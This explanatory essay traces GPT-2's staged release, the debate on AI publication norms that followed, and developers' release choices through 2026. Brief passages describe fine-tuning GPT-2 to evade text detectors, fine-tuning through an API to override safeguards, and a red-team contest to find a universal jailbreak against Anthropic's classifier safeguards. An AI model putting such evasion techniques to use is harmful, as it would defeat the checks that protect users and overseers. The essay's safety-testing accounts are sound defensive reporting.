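# The legacy of GPT-2's staged release: publication norms and model release since 2019

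## What did OpenAI do with GPT-2 in 2019, and what was it testing?

On 14 February 2019, the San Francisco laboratory OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that produces text. It has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and OpenAI trained it only to predict the next word from all the words before it. The training text was 40GB from 8 million web pages, which OpenAI gathered by following links that users of the forum site Reddit had posted and other users had voted up. GPT-2 could continue almost any opening with paragraphs of plausible prose, but its quality was erratic. On familiar subjects such as Brexit, it gave a reasonable sample about half the time, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water. Without further training, it could also attempt translation, summaries and question answering, though not very well.

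People remember GPT-2 at least as much for how OpenAI released it as for the model itself. OpenAI published a paper about the model but initially withheld the full version, releasing GPT-2 in four steps over nine months. It presented the process as a test case for other AI developers.

### The February announcement

Most importantly, OpenAI withheld the full model's weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has them can run and modify the model without its maker's involvement. OpenAI also withheld the dataset and the training code. Along with the paper, it released a much smaller version of the model and the code for generating text with it.

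OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave concern about "malicious applications of the technology" as the reason for withholding the full model. It named four: generating misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money). People were already doing all four by hand, but OpenAI worried that a model would make them cheap.

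The phrase "too dangerous to release", still associated with GPT-2, comes from the press and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI was much less certain, calling its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and saying it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It was more confident that AI researchers would eventually need publication norms, meaning shared expectations about what they publish, when, and after what review. Researchers in biotechnology and cybersecurity had long debated such norms, and OpenAI hoped GPT-2 would serve as a case study for a similar debate in AI.

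OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2 and publish their copy. It expected withholding the model only to limit how many organisations could do this at first and to give the field more time to talk.

The staged release was a loose experiment. OpenAI set no measure of success in February and did not release a second GPT-2 in the ordinary way for comparison. But the release could set a precedent. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, described it in roughly those terms in MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). He argued that a field that hopes to build artificial general intelligence will need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and has to create them if there are none.

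### Four steps, and a name for them in May

The February post contained no schedule for releasing the larger models, only a promise to discuss the strategy again in six months. The term "staged release" arrived with an update in May, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's stance. OpenAI defined it as the gradual release of a family of models over time, so that people could assess the models' properties, discuss the implications and evaluate the effects after each stage. This is staging by model: weaker versions go out first and stronger ones later. (A developer can also stage by audience, giving one model to a small group and then to wider ones.)

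| 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First version of a technical report, a template agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A stronger detector, an updated report |

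OpenAI's early posts put the two smallest models at 117 and 345 million parameters; the table has its later counts.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in order of size, starting with the smallest model. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the technical report on the whole process, argues that larger models wrote coherent text more reliably, so researchers could use a small model to anticipate problems with a larger one while the stakes were still low. Most of the report's authors worked at OpenAI, and several others belonged to the outside teams that studied the model.

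When OpenAI released the 355-million-parameter model in May, it listed the factors it had considered: how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help that took, how soon others would replicate the model, what uses and misuses had appeared, and how strong the demand was for good uses. It judged that many actors could already train a similar model. It did not say what result for any of these factors would have stopped the release.

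### Partnership-based sharing

The May update also introduced a second mechanism, partnership-based sharing, in which a developer gives an unreleased model to chosen outside researchers under a legal agreement. Outsiders could then study the full GPT-2 while the public had only the smaller versions. OpenAI settled on four institutions:

- Cornell University studied how readily people believe disinformation that a language model has written.
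- The Middlebury Institute's Center on Terrorism, Extremism, and Counterterrorism studied how extremists could use GPT-2.
- The University of Oregon developed tests for bias in the model's output.
- The University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods can still detect GPT-2's text after someone has trained the model further on a specialised subject.

Some partners received the model itself, and others received a secure interface for sampling from it. Solaiman and colleagues published a summary of the contract. A partner could use the model only in internal research for purposes that OpenAI had approved, could not pass it on, and had to report on its work every four weeks. It also had to submit any manuscript for a safety review 30 days before sending it to a publisher, and OpenAI could refuse permission to publish, though only on safety grounds. The contract limited OpenAI's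 liability but not the partner's.

These terms matter for reading the evidence because much of what OpenAI learned from outside came from researchers working under them. The first Cornell survey used a version of GPT-2 that anyone could download. But the later journal article, *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (Kreps, McCain and Brundage, 2020), disclosed early access under a non-disclosure agreement, and Miles Brundage was an OpenAI employee.

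### The evidence behind the August and November releases

When OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter model in August, it reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged a GPT-2 article credible, compared with 83% for a real *New York Times* article. Sarah Kreps of Cornell and Miles McCain had described the survey in a *Foreign Affairs* article that Al Majalla reprinted as *Not Your Father’s Bots*. They gave the public version of GPT-2 the first two paragraphs of a *Times* story about the seizure of a North Korean ship, had it write 20 continuations, and picked the three most convincing. Each of 500 respondents then read the two original paragraphs followed by either one of those three continuations or the rest of the real story.

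The 72% figure is for the most convincing of three texts that people had selected from 20, and every reader had read real journalism just before it. The least convincing of the three still convinced 58%. Kreps and McCain defended the selection as realistic because a disinformation campaign would also discard the nonsense. That seems right for a campaign with staff, but it applies less to the flood of automated text that OpenAI had warned of in February.

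OpenAI wrote that survey results like these made it more cautious about releasing language models, but it released a larger one in the same post because other considerations outweighed the survey. Its monitoring had found no malicious use, and programmers and writers had used the smaller models for code completion and grammar correction. OpenAI had also spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2.

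For the November decision, Kreps and McCain ran another survey, this time without a person selecting the stories. OpenAI generated 300 stories with each of the three larger models, and a script removed advertisements and similar text. For each model, 200 people on Amazon's crowdwork platform Mechanical Turk read a story and rated how believable, accurate and clear it was. Kreps and McCain combined the ratings into a score out of 10. The 355-million-parameter model averaged 6.07, the 774-million-parameter model 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

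OpenAI counted this in favour of release. It had released the 774-million-parameter model in August and could not take it back, so in November it had to weigh only the harm the full model would add. On this measure, the full model added 0.19 points, a difference too small to be statistically significant with 200 readers per model. The earlier step from 355 million to 774 million parameters had added 0.65 points.

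The inference is reasonable, but it relies on the average. Solaiman and colleagues noted that the full model's advantage lay mostly in its best output. Its stories received perfect marks on all three ratings from 19 readers, against 14 for the 774-million-parameter model. Someone who picks the best texts by hand, as in the first survey, would therefore gain more from the full model than the averages suggest. Judging each release against the last is also a problem, because a series of small steps can add up to a large change without any single step looking large enough to refuse.

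Credibility was only a proxy for harm. Readers often noticed errors in the stories and explained them away, which is worrying. But Kreps and colleagues reported in 2020 that reading the synthetic articles did little to change people's views on policy. OpenAI made its decisions before this result was published.

OpenAI also built a detector by training RoBERTa, an existing language model designed for analysing text, to tell GPT-2's output from human writing. The detector was about 95% accurate on text from the full model. OpenAI judged this too low to rely on alone, and had estimated in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy. If 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website were synthetic, and the detector were right 95% of the time about both kinds, it would catch 95 synthetic posts and wrongly flag 495 human ones.

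A determined user could also make detection harder by fine-tuning GPT-2, that is, training it further on a narrow set of texts. When Solaiman and colleagues fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell to 76%. The Middlebury team fine-tuned it on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and it produced propaganda largely consistent with each ideology. The one detector they tried missed most of this propaganda but almost never mistook human writing for a machine's, so even a few flagged texts from one source would be grounds for suspicion.

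The detection results also gave OpenAI a reason to publish. Detectors trained on the output of large models worked well on text from small ones, but detectors trained on the output of small models did not work well on text from large ones. OpenAI said it was releasing the full model to help people detect GPT-2's output.

Finally, OpenAI looked for actual misuse by monitoring public websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. It saw some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly among people who did not understand the technology well. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk, which had declined by mid-May, to the press attention that followed the February announcement. In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. States and skilled criminal groups do not plan on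 public forums, and people disagree about how much the lack of evidence proves.

### What other groups did in the meantime

Several developers held models back during the same months, and there is evidence that GPT-2 was a reason for some of them. In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model that writes and detects fake news. They did not release the large versions at first, and Lawfare reported in October 2019 that this decision rested partly on OpenAI's argument. The start-up AI21 Labs released only a 345 million parameter version of its text generator, and justified the size by pointing to the Grover and GPT-2 models that were already public. Hugging Face, a company that makes language software, published a chatbot with a discussion of its ethics and kept a larger model private. OpenAI said that both Hugging Face and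 the Grover team had explicitly adopted a staged approach like its own.

Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, is the clearest case of someone persuaded not to release a model. He trained a 1.5 billion parameter copy of GPT-2 with free computing time from Google and 600 to 800 euros of his own. In June, he announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish the copy on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. He decided against it after talking to other researchers.

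By then, Leahy had tested his copy with OpenAI's help and found it far weaker than the original. On one standard test of predicting text, where lower scores are better, GPT-2 scored 8.63 and his model 109.47. In his *Addendum*, Leahy doubted that his model was as dangerous as even the smallest GPT-2. He still kept it private because someone might use it as a shortcut to a better model, and because publishing it would have weakened his own case for restraint.

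Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, came to the opposite conclusion. In August, after OpenAI had released the 774 million parameter model, they published the weights of a 1.5 billion parameter replica that scored close to the original on most tests. They had no earlier experience with language models and adapted Grover's code. Google provided the computing, which they estimated would cost about $50,000. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues argued in *OpenGPT-2* that many others could do the same, and that the best available tools for spotting machine-written text were models of the same kind as those that wrote it.

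The November release gave the public little that it could not already get. Nvidia had trained a model of 8.3 billion parameters in August, and OpenAI acknowledged that others had since released models larger than its own. OpenAI wrote that it had kept to its plan in order to give the community "a test case of a full staged release process". The experiment had begun in February as a decision to withhold the full model, but by November OpenAI was testing the staged process itself, and completing it had become part of the purpose.

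### Three recommendations

Solaiman and colleagues ended with advice for other developers, drawn mostly from what had gone badly. Weighing harms against benefits before publication had proved difficult, so they first recommended building frameworks for making such tradeoffs, with help from people outside AI research. OpenAI had begun work on this in June with the Partnership on AI, a coalition of companies and non-profit organisations.

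The report's second recommendation was infrastructure for sharing the work of risk analysis. OpenAI had negotiated every partnership separately and in detail, and concluded that no standard agreement would suit everyone. The report suggested vetting researchers once and then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some holders of genetic data do. It also warned that each additional partner makes a leak more likely, and that private sharing can shut out researchers who can't afford to train their own models.

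The third was for channels of communication between laboratories. Whether withholding a model achieves anything depends on who else is about to publish one, and OpenAI had been largely unable to find out. Before the February announcement, it did not know whether or how soon other laboratories would develop and publish similar systems. OpenAI said that even after months of conversations, it was often unclear whom to approach at another organisation, or how two organisations should discuss their unreleased research.

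## Did AI research get the publication norms that OpenAI called for?

AI research mostly did not get the publication norms that OpenAI called for. The Partnership on AI (PAI), a coalition that worked with OpenAI on these norms from 2019, published recommendations in 2021, and a leading conference began asking authors about the harms their work could do. But AI researchers did not agree on a rule for when to withhold work. By 2025 at least one leading laboratory was delaying papers to protect its commercial position, which is not what OpenAI had asked for.

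### From a dinner to a white paper

GPT-2 led directly to PAI's work on publication norms. In early March 2019, a few weeks after the announcement, PAI and OpenAI hosted a dinner for members of the AI community. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?* (Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, 2019) says that OpenAI's decision to withhold the model inspired the dinner.

The guests played the review panel of an imaginary technology company. They had to decide whether to publish the paper, code, training data and trained model for invented breakthroughs, such as a program that generates realistic video or one that finds security holes in software. Because another laboratory might soon publish something similar, Leibowicz and colleagues suggested treating a decision to withhold as a delay of months or years, and asking what people could do with that time. Many guests thought it was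 easier to change a project at the design stage than to withhold the finished work.

Afterwards, PAI surveyed 20 researchers, a sample it called unscientific. Some thought openness was still best in almost all cases, some favoured a review before publication, and others favoured sharing within trusted groups. But they agreed that if the field restricted publication, laboratories should follow common standards.

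By November 2019, some PAI members were testing processes based on its project. Solaiman and colleagues gave two examples: Salesforce's decision to publish a language model called CTRL, and a contest for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake videos), which Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon designed with advice from a PAI steering committee. These effects were real but modest. *GPT-2 Kickstarted the Conversation About Publication Norms in the AI Research Community*, by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, credited OpenAI with starting the debate but acknowledged that researchers had not agreed on firm norms in 2019.

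PAI kept consulting in 2020, holding two public meetings in May with the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, a non-profit. The institute's subsequent *Report on Publications Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) called for compulsory impact statements, extra pages for papers, and tools to help researchers decide what to publish. The institute also considered the danger that new norms would create a "black market" for AI research.

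### Six recommendations

The project's main result was *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, a white paper that Partnership on AI (PAI) published on 6 May 2021. It covers "downstream consequences", PAI's term for the effects of research on society, usually once people apply it. PAI described GPT-2's staged release as a recent pilot in responsible publication. Miles Brundage of OpenAI was among those who gave feedback on the paper.

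| Audience | What PAI recommended |
|---|---|
| Individual researchers | Report additional information in papers; make it normal to discuss downstream consequences |
| Research leaders | Review consequences earlier in a project; commend researchers who identify harms |
| Conferences and journals | Assess how well authors engage with consequences; set up a separate review for risky papers |

Researchers would report their paper's contribution, their reasons for doing the work, its possible consequences, and how much computing power it took. The computing figure helps other people reproduce the work and estimate its environmental impact. PAI also wanted it to help show what resources someone else would need to train a similar model, and therefore which malicious groups could do so. The Brown students' estimate that their copy of GPT-2 cost $50,000 is this kind of information.

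PAI's rule of thumb was that the amount of original reflection on society in a paper should be proportional to the paper's contribution, so a sentence or two might be enough for a small improvement. Any improvement to facial recognition could be used for surveillance, for example, and there is little value in restating that risk in every paper. Authors should discuss what their own advance makes newly possible and cite other work for the rest.

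This saves effort, but it has the same weakness as judging each GPT-2 release against the last, because a series of small advances in separate papers can add up to a dangerous technology. PAI acknowledged that a small improvement could be enough to bring a harmful technology into widespread use, and left such cases to the separate review.

Research leaders were advised to ask about consequences while a team is still choosing its project, either in regular conversations or through a formal approval process. They were also advised to praise people who point out problems, because those people have good reasons to keep quiet, since they could lose funding or a competitor could publish first while their own paper sits in review.

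PAI wanted peer reviewers at conferences and journals to assess how thoroughly authors had considered the consequences of their work, much as they assess whether authors know the earlier literature. Reviewers would not judge whether a paper was too harmful to publish in full, because authors would list fewer risks if listing them could lead to rejection. A separate panel with experts from several fields would consider that question, and could ask the authors to remove details, release the work in stages or restrict the code to vetted people.

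### What PAI thought could go wrong

PAI acknowledged that its own advice carried risks. Researchers who have been through a review may believe they have covered every risk, and so be less prepared for one they missed. The proportionality rule gives authors a reason to understate their contribution. Companies might write about minor problems to distract from the risks of their core business. A careful account of possible misuse could also help someone plan it, so PAI suggested redacting parts of such accounts before publication.

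PAI also worried that reviewers who focus on consequences could discourage basic research, which often has no obvious application, or reject harmless work. It thought that publishing as widely as possible was the responsible choice for most research.

The consultations had not produced a consensus. Some researchers thought the consequences of their work were outside their remit, while others felt responsible but did not know what to do. People who agreed on the importance of good outcomes often disagreed strongly about how to weigh openness against possible harm. PAI decided that AI research was moving too fast to wait for agreement. That decision is defensible, but it means the white paper proposes norms rather than recording ones researchers already held. PAI also stated that the document did not represent the views of any particular member.

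### The missing guidance on releasing models

OpenAI published GPT-2's research paper on the first day but held back the model, and PAI recommended much less about releasing models than about publishing papers. PAI defined "publication" broadly enough to include blog posts and open-source code. But a conference has little control over which model weights a company puts on its own website, and PAI gave research leaders no criteria for deciding when to release a model. Apart from citing GPT-2 as a pilot, PAI treated staged release mainly as one way to handle a risky paper, to be used rarely.

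PAI recognised that AI often has no clear line between sharing research and deploying a product, and it listed common protocols for deployment as unfinished work. Aviation, by comparison, already had safety standards and ways to hold companies accountable.

PAI had come closer to GPT-2's problem in the draft resources on its project page. There, PAI distinguished several ways to time a release:

- A delayed release waits until safeguards are in place.
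- A staged release starts with less sophisticated versions.
- An "evented" release waits for a trigger, such as another group getting close to publishing similar work.
- A timed release happens on a date that the developer announces in advance.
- Periodic evaluation commits the developer only to a date for reconsidering.

In February 2019, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months, an approach closest to periodic evaluation. It switched to a staged release in May.

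PAI also suggested a way for researchers to delay publishing a paper without losing credit for a discovery. They could publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short code computed from its text, and use it later to show that they had already written the paper. The white paper left out most of this detail. In 2022, researchers at Stanford University were still calling for community norms on releasing foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many uses). PAI issued separate guidance on deployment in 2023.

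### Lessons from computer security and biology

OpenAI and PAI looked to fields with more experience of dangerous research. In computer security, the usual practice is coordinated disclosure, in which someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately, allows time for a fix, and then publishes.

This depends on someone being able to fix the flaw. PAI used realistic fake video as an example of where the analogy fails, because the weakness lies in human vision, which no company can update. A developer could warn researchers who work on detection, but it would have to check who was genuine, and those it turned away might accuse it of gatekeeping. It is also hard to find the right people without revealing that the technology exists. Leibowicz and colleagues had similarly argued after the dinner that only a small minority of security bugs are as widespread and structural as the problem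 of synthetic video.

PAI thought a key question was when publication helps defenders more than attackers. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) addresses the same question. GPT-2 shows why the answer from computer security does not carry over easily to AI. Releasing the full model helped people build detectors, but every website would have had to run one and deal with its mistakes. Attackers could also keep trying to get past a detector, whereas a software patch closes a particular hole.

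Biology has more formal institutions. Laboratories follow biosafety levels, which match precautions to the danger of the work, and PAI suggested sorting AI research into similar risk levels. Work would receive extra scrutiny if it made an activity vastly more scalable or enabled a machine to impersonate people. GPT-2 would probably have met both criteria, given what OpenAI feared in February 2019.

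The United States also has a National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which has advised on whether to publish research in the life sciences. It was a response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the anthrax attacks that followed, and PAI hoped AI researchers would not wait for an equivalent event. The board's record is mixed. It once recommended redacting parts of some research, then reversed that after seeing a revised manuscript, so nobody found out whether the researchers and journals would have complied. PAI also pointed to a journal that published a method for making horsepox in 2018, despite microbiologists' concerns that it could help someone bring back smallpox. Biologists still disagree about the hard cases, even with institutions that AI researchers could copy.

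### What the NeurIPS conference did

In 2020, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to include a "broader impact statement" discussing the positive and negative effects of their work on society. The statement did not count towards the page limit.

The name of the NeurIPS "broader impact" statement caused confusion. The US National Science Foundation uses "broader impacts" mainly for the benefits of research, and PAI reported that some people understood the NeurIPS requirement this way. Others thought they should discuss only harms, and others included research ethics and research culture. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the statement with a checklist on reproducibility, transparency, research ethics and societal impact. It also began using the clearer phrase "negative societal impacts" for harms. PAI welcomed the checklist because it gave authors and reviewers more structure.

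GPT-2 may have made these changes seem more urgent, but there is little evidence that it caused them. In March 2018, eleven months before OpenAI announced GPT-2, computing researchers proposed using peer review to reduce the harms of technology, and PAI acknowledged building on their proposal. PAI's white paper cannot have caused the changes either, because NeurIPS introduced both the statement and the checklist before the paper was published. Asking authors to describe possible harms also does not establish a norm about when to withhold work.

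### How laboratories decide what to publish now

In spring 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former scientists described stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, which they said were meant to protect the company's edge in AI, according to The Next Web's summary of the report, *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025).

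DeepMind's new rules include a six-month embargo on papers it considers strategic, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. One DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company now publishing Google's Transformer paper, which introduced the design that GPT-2 and its successors use. According to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*, scientists also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

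DeepMind's six-month embargo resembles the delayed release on PAI's list, but PAI wanted developers to use the delay to prepare safeguards, while DeepMind's delay, according to these accounts, protects Google's lead. Holding back findings about a model's weaknesses could make it harder for other people to prepare. PAI had worried about companies protecting their intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility", but the policy the DeepMind scientists described was openly about competition.

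The effect on the number of papers looks modest so far. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the industry-funded share of AI papers rose from under 2% in 2015 to over 11% in 2020, then fell by 14% in relative terms. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026), which covers five AI conferences up to 2024, also finds that industry participation declined after peaking between 2018 and 2021. The remaining industry papers document their methods better. One explanation the study offers is that companies publish code and data when these no longer give them a competitive edge. If so, counting papers understates the change, because the most valuable results are the most likely to be missing.

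The Information (2026) reported in June that Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of Databricks and Perplexity, was encouraging academics to publish more open research because frontier AI companies were publishing less.

Companies have also moved away from the kind of reporting that PAI recommended. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, part of its 2026 survey of AI, found that developers no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training time for several of the most resource-intensive models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders need these figures to estimate how much computing power a model took. OpenAI disclosed GPT-2's parameter count and training data size even while withholding the model. PAI also wanted computing power reported because of its environmental impact, and Stanford University (2025) found that ten AI companies disclosed nothing about their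 energy use, carbon emissions or water use.

Companies still publish research on safety. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 safety and reliability papers from five leading AI companies and six universities. It found that the companies' research increasingly concentrated on work done before deployment, such as testing models and aligning them with their developers' intentions. Downstream consequences mostly appear once people are using a system.

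PAI's advice to commend researchers who identify harms has also met resistance. In November 2026, DeepMind staff were petitioning to remove a contract clause that forbids them to criticise the company, even after they leave. Google said it did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees and had begun removing it from new contracts, but it had not changed the old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee thought an unenforceable clause could only be meant to intimidate people.

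Outside researchers face a similar problem. In October 2026, Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish because they were concerned that the findings could reveal trade secrets. OpenAI's 2019 contract with its GPT-2 partners allowed it to block a paper only on safety grounds.

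## How have developers released their models since GPT-2?

Developers have never agreed on how to release models, and they have tried almost every option since GPT-2. Some keep a model on their own servers, where people can use it but can't copy it, and others publish the weights. OpenAI staged GPT-2's release by publishing progressively larger versions of the model. Developers who stage a release now usually give the model to a small group of users first, then to more people.

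### Six levels of access

Irene Solaiman led the GPT-2 release at OpenAI and later moved to Hugging Face, which ran a large website for sharing models. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), she argued that "open" and "closed" were too crude as categories and described six levels of access.

| Level | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing; they may not know the system exists | DeepMind's Gopher |
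| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as the developer releases it in steps | GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into a website or app and read the results | ChatGPT |
| API | Connect their own programs to the model, test it systematically and sometimes fine-tune it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Run, study and modify the model on their own computers | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of this, and also examine the training data and code | BLOOM |

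An API (application programming interface) lets one program use another. With hosted and API access, the model runs on servers its developer controls. A developer can also restrict hosted, API or downloadable access to people it has approved, which Solaiman called gating.

The staged level doesn't fit well with the other five because it describes how a release proceeds over time, and a staged release can end at any of the others. Solaiman classified each system by its original release, so GPT-2 counts as staged even though anyone can now download it.

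The main tension in Solaiman's framework is between concentrating power and controlling risk. If a model stays closed, a few rich companies decide what it does and whose values it reflects, and outsiders can't check their work. If its weights are public, many more people can study it, but they can also remove its safety filters. Solaiman did not think any level of openness was always the safest. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Responsible Release and Accountability for Generative AI Systems*, she pointed out that University of Maryland researchers were able to test a method of watermarking AI text on OPT because Meta had made the model accessible.

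### Did GPT-2 make the field more closed?

Solaiman placed well-known systems from 2018 to 2022 on a timeline and found that developers closed or limited access to language models more often after GPT-2's staged release. Models with fewer than six billion parameters were mostly more open, while large companies tended to close their more powerful models. Google and DeepMind kept the most systems fully closed. OpenAI restricted access without fully closing it more often than any other company.

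The most open systems came from groups founded to be open, such as EleutherAI and BigScience. EleutherAI's founders included Connor Leahy, the student who had kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019. BigScience, a community of more than 1,000 researchers, built the language model BLOOM.

Solaiman told Hendrix that GPT-2 was an inflection point, after which systems "really started to close". She knew the release from the inside, but her timeline can show only that the closing came later, not that GPT-2 caused it. The timeline covers only about a year before GPT-2, is not exhaustive, and leaves out fine-tuned and updated versions of models. Over the same years, language models also became more expensive to build and more valuable to sell, and more large companies began making them. Those companies would have had reasons to keep their models private even if OpenAI had released all of GPT-2 at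 once.

### From GPT-3 to gpt-oss

OpenAI released GPT-3, GPT-2's much larger successor, in June 2020 through an API that at first only let users send requests and receive text. It gave three main reasons. Selling access would pay for its research, few customers could afford to run such a large model themselves, and an API would let it respond to misuse, whereas it could not take back published weights. The last reason continues the argument OpenAI had made about GPT-2. But all three reasons favored an API, so we can't tell from this release how much OpenAI would have given up for safety alone.

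OpenAI released its image generator DALL·E 2 as a hosted service in 2022 and added an API seven months later. Stability AI similarly planned to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, first hosting the model and then publishing its weights. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The leak shortened the time for studying the model, but Stability AI had always intended to make the weights public.

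In February 2023, Meta released its language model LLaMA through gated release, offering the weights to researchers who applied for them, and someone soon posted a copy online. OpenAI had warned of this risk in its 2019 report. Solaiman said the leak made people wonder whether they could trust gated release at all or should close their models fully. Meta instead published the weights of later versions itself.

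Open releases can also serve a company's interests. On 1 October 2022, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, emailed its board about releasing a language model with roughly GPT-3's abilities that could run on ordinary computers. He wanted to release it soon, "before Stability or someone else does". He thought such releases discouraged others from publishing equally powerful models and made it "harder for new efforts to get funded". The email came out in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, published the passage.

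In an email, Altman proposed publishing a model partly to weaken competitors, which is a good reason not to assume that companies withhold models for profit and publish them for the public good. OpenAI did not release such a model at the time, and one email is not a full account of its strategy.

OpenAI next announced an open language model in spring 2025. Its chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, called it "our first since GPT-2" in a statement quoted by Willison (2025). He mentioned GPT-2 as a date, not as a precedent for how to release a model. He gave commercial reasons for the release, saying that start-ups and developers wanted to fine-tune models for special tasks, run them on their own premises and keep full control of their data.

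OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking, as an attacker might. It reported that even this version stayed below the "high" capability level in its safety rules and added little to what other open-weight models could already do. The Middlebury team had tested GPT-2 in a similar way. Testing a modified version is the right approach for an open-weight release, because the developer can't stop people from modifying the model afterwards. The comparison with other open models has the same weakness as OpenAI's comparison of each GPT-2 release with the previous one.

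### Why developers began to stage by audience

Releasing the smallest models first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, works only if the problems found in smaller models predict those of larger ones, and they may not. Solaiman cited research in which GPT-3 had a significantly higher potential than GPT-2 for generating extremist text.

Staging by audience avoids this problem because the first users work with the model that the developer eventually wants to release. But it depends on choosing those users well and on keeping the model from spreading beyond them, which is much easier if the developer never shares the weights.

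With an API, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can require an account, limit each person's use, block someone who breaks the rules, or switch the model off. Weights are a file that people can copy, keep and share. When Hugging Face took down GPT-4chan, a model that someone had fine-tuned on posts from an abusive internet forum, it stopped further downloads from its own site but could not delete the copies people already had. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that a developer also can't monitor people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

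API control has limits too. Fine-tuning through an API can override a model's safeguards, and thieves can steal the keys that identify paying users. Researchers used OpenAI's API to work out the sizes of its GPT-3 models, which it had not disclosed. API control can also hinder legitimate research, because a developer can change a model without notice and researchers may then be unable to repeat an experiment.

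### Claude Mythos

In April 2026, the AI company Anthropic staged the release of its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, by audience, restricting it to security researchers instead of making it generally available. Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities, and was mainly concerned about computer security. Mythos had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, according to *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026). An attacker with the same model could have exploited flaws like these before anyone fixed them.

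Anthropic therefore gave the model first to organisations that could fix the flaws, in a programme called Project Glasswing. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*. They used the model through APIs and never held its weights. By the time Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

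Anthropic's sharing of Mythos with its Glasswing partners resembles the partnership-based sharing of GPT-2 in 2019, but the purpose was different. GPT-2's four university partners studied what the model could do, whereas the Glasswing partners used Mythos to repair software before attackers had an equally good tool. The Partnership on AI had wanted developers to use release delays this way. Anthropic did not cite GPT-2 on its Glasswing page or in its June announcement, so the resemblance is not evidence that GPT-2's release influenced Anthropic's approach.

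On 9 June, Anthropic released a public version, Claude Fable 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that less than three months earlier the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. Fable 5 was the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, whereas OpenAI had offered the public smaller, weaker versions of GPT-2. In Fable, separate AI systems called classifiers checked for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and passed them to an older, less capable model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. In Mythos 5, which was for the Glasswing partners, Anthropic lifted the hacking safeguards.

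Anthropic supported the release with tests of these safeguards. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours in a contest to find a "universal jailbreak", a trick that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of requests, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thought it was probably impossible to prevent such jailbreaks completely, and aimed to make them slow and difficult enough that it could catch them in time. OpenAI had no comparable protection for GPT-2, because a developer can't force people who download a model's weights to use a filter.

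Access then changed several times within three weeks.

| 2026 | Who could use the models |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 organisations (Mythos Preview) |
| 9 June | The public (Fable 5); Glasswing partners (Mythos 5) |
| 12 June | No customers |
| 26 June | Selected US organisations (Mythos 5 only) |
| 1 July | The public again (Fable 5) |
| 9 November | The public (Fable 5.2); organisations that apply and pass verification (Mythos 5.2) |

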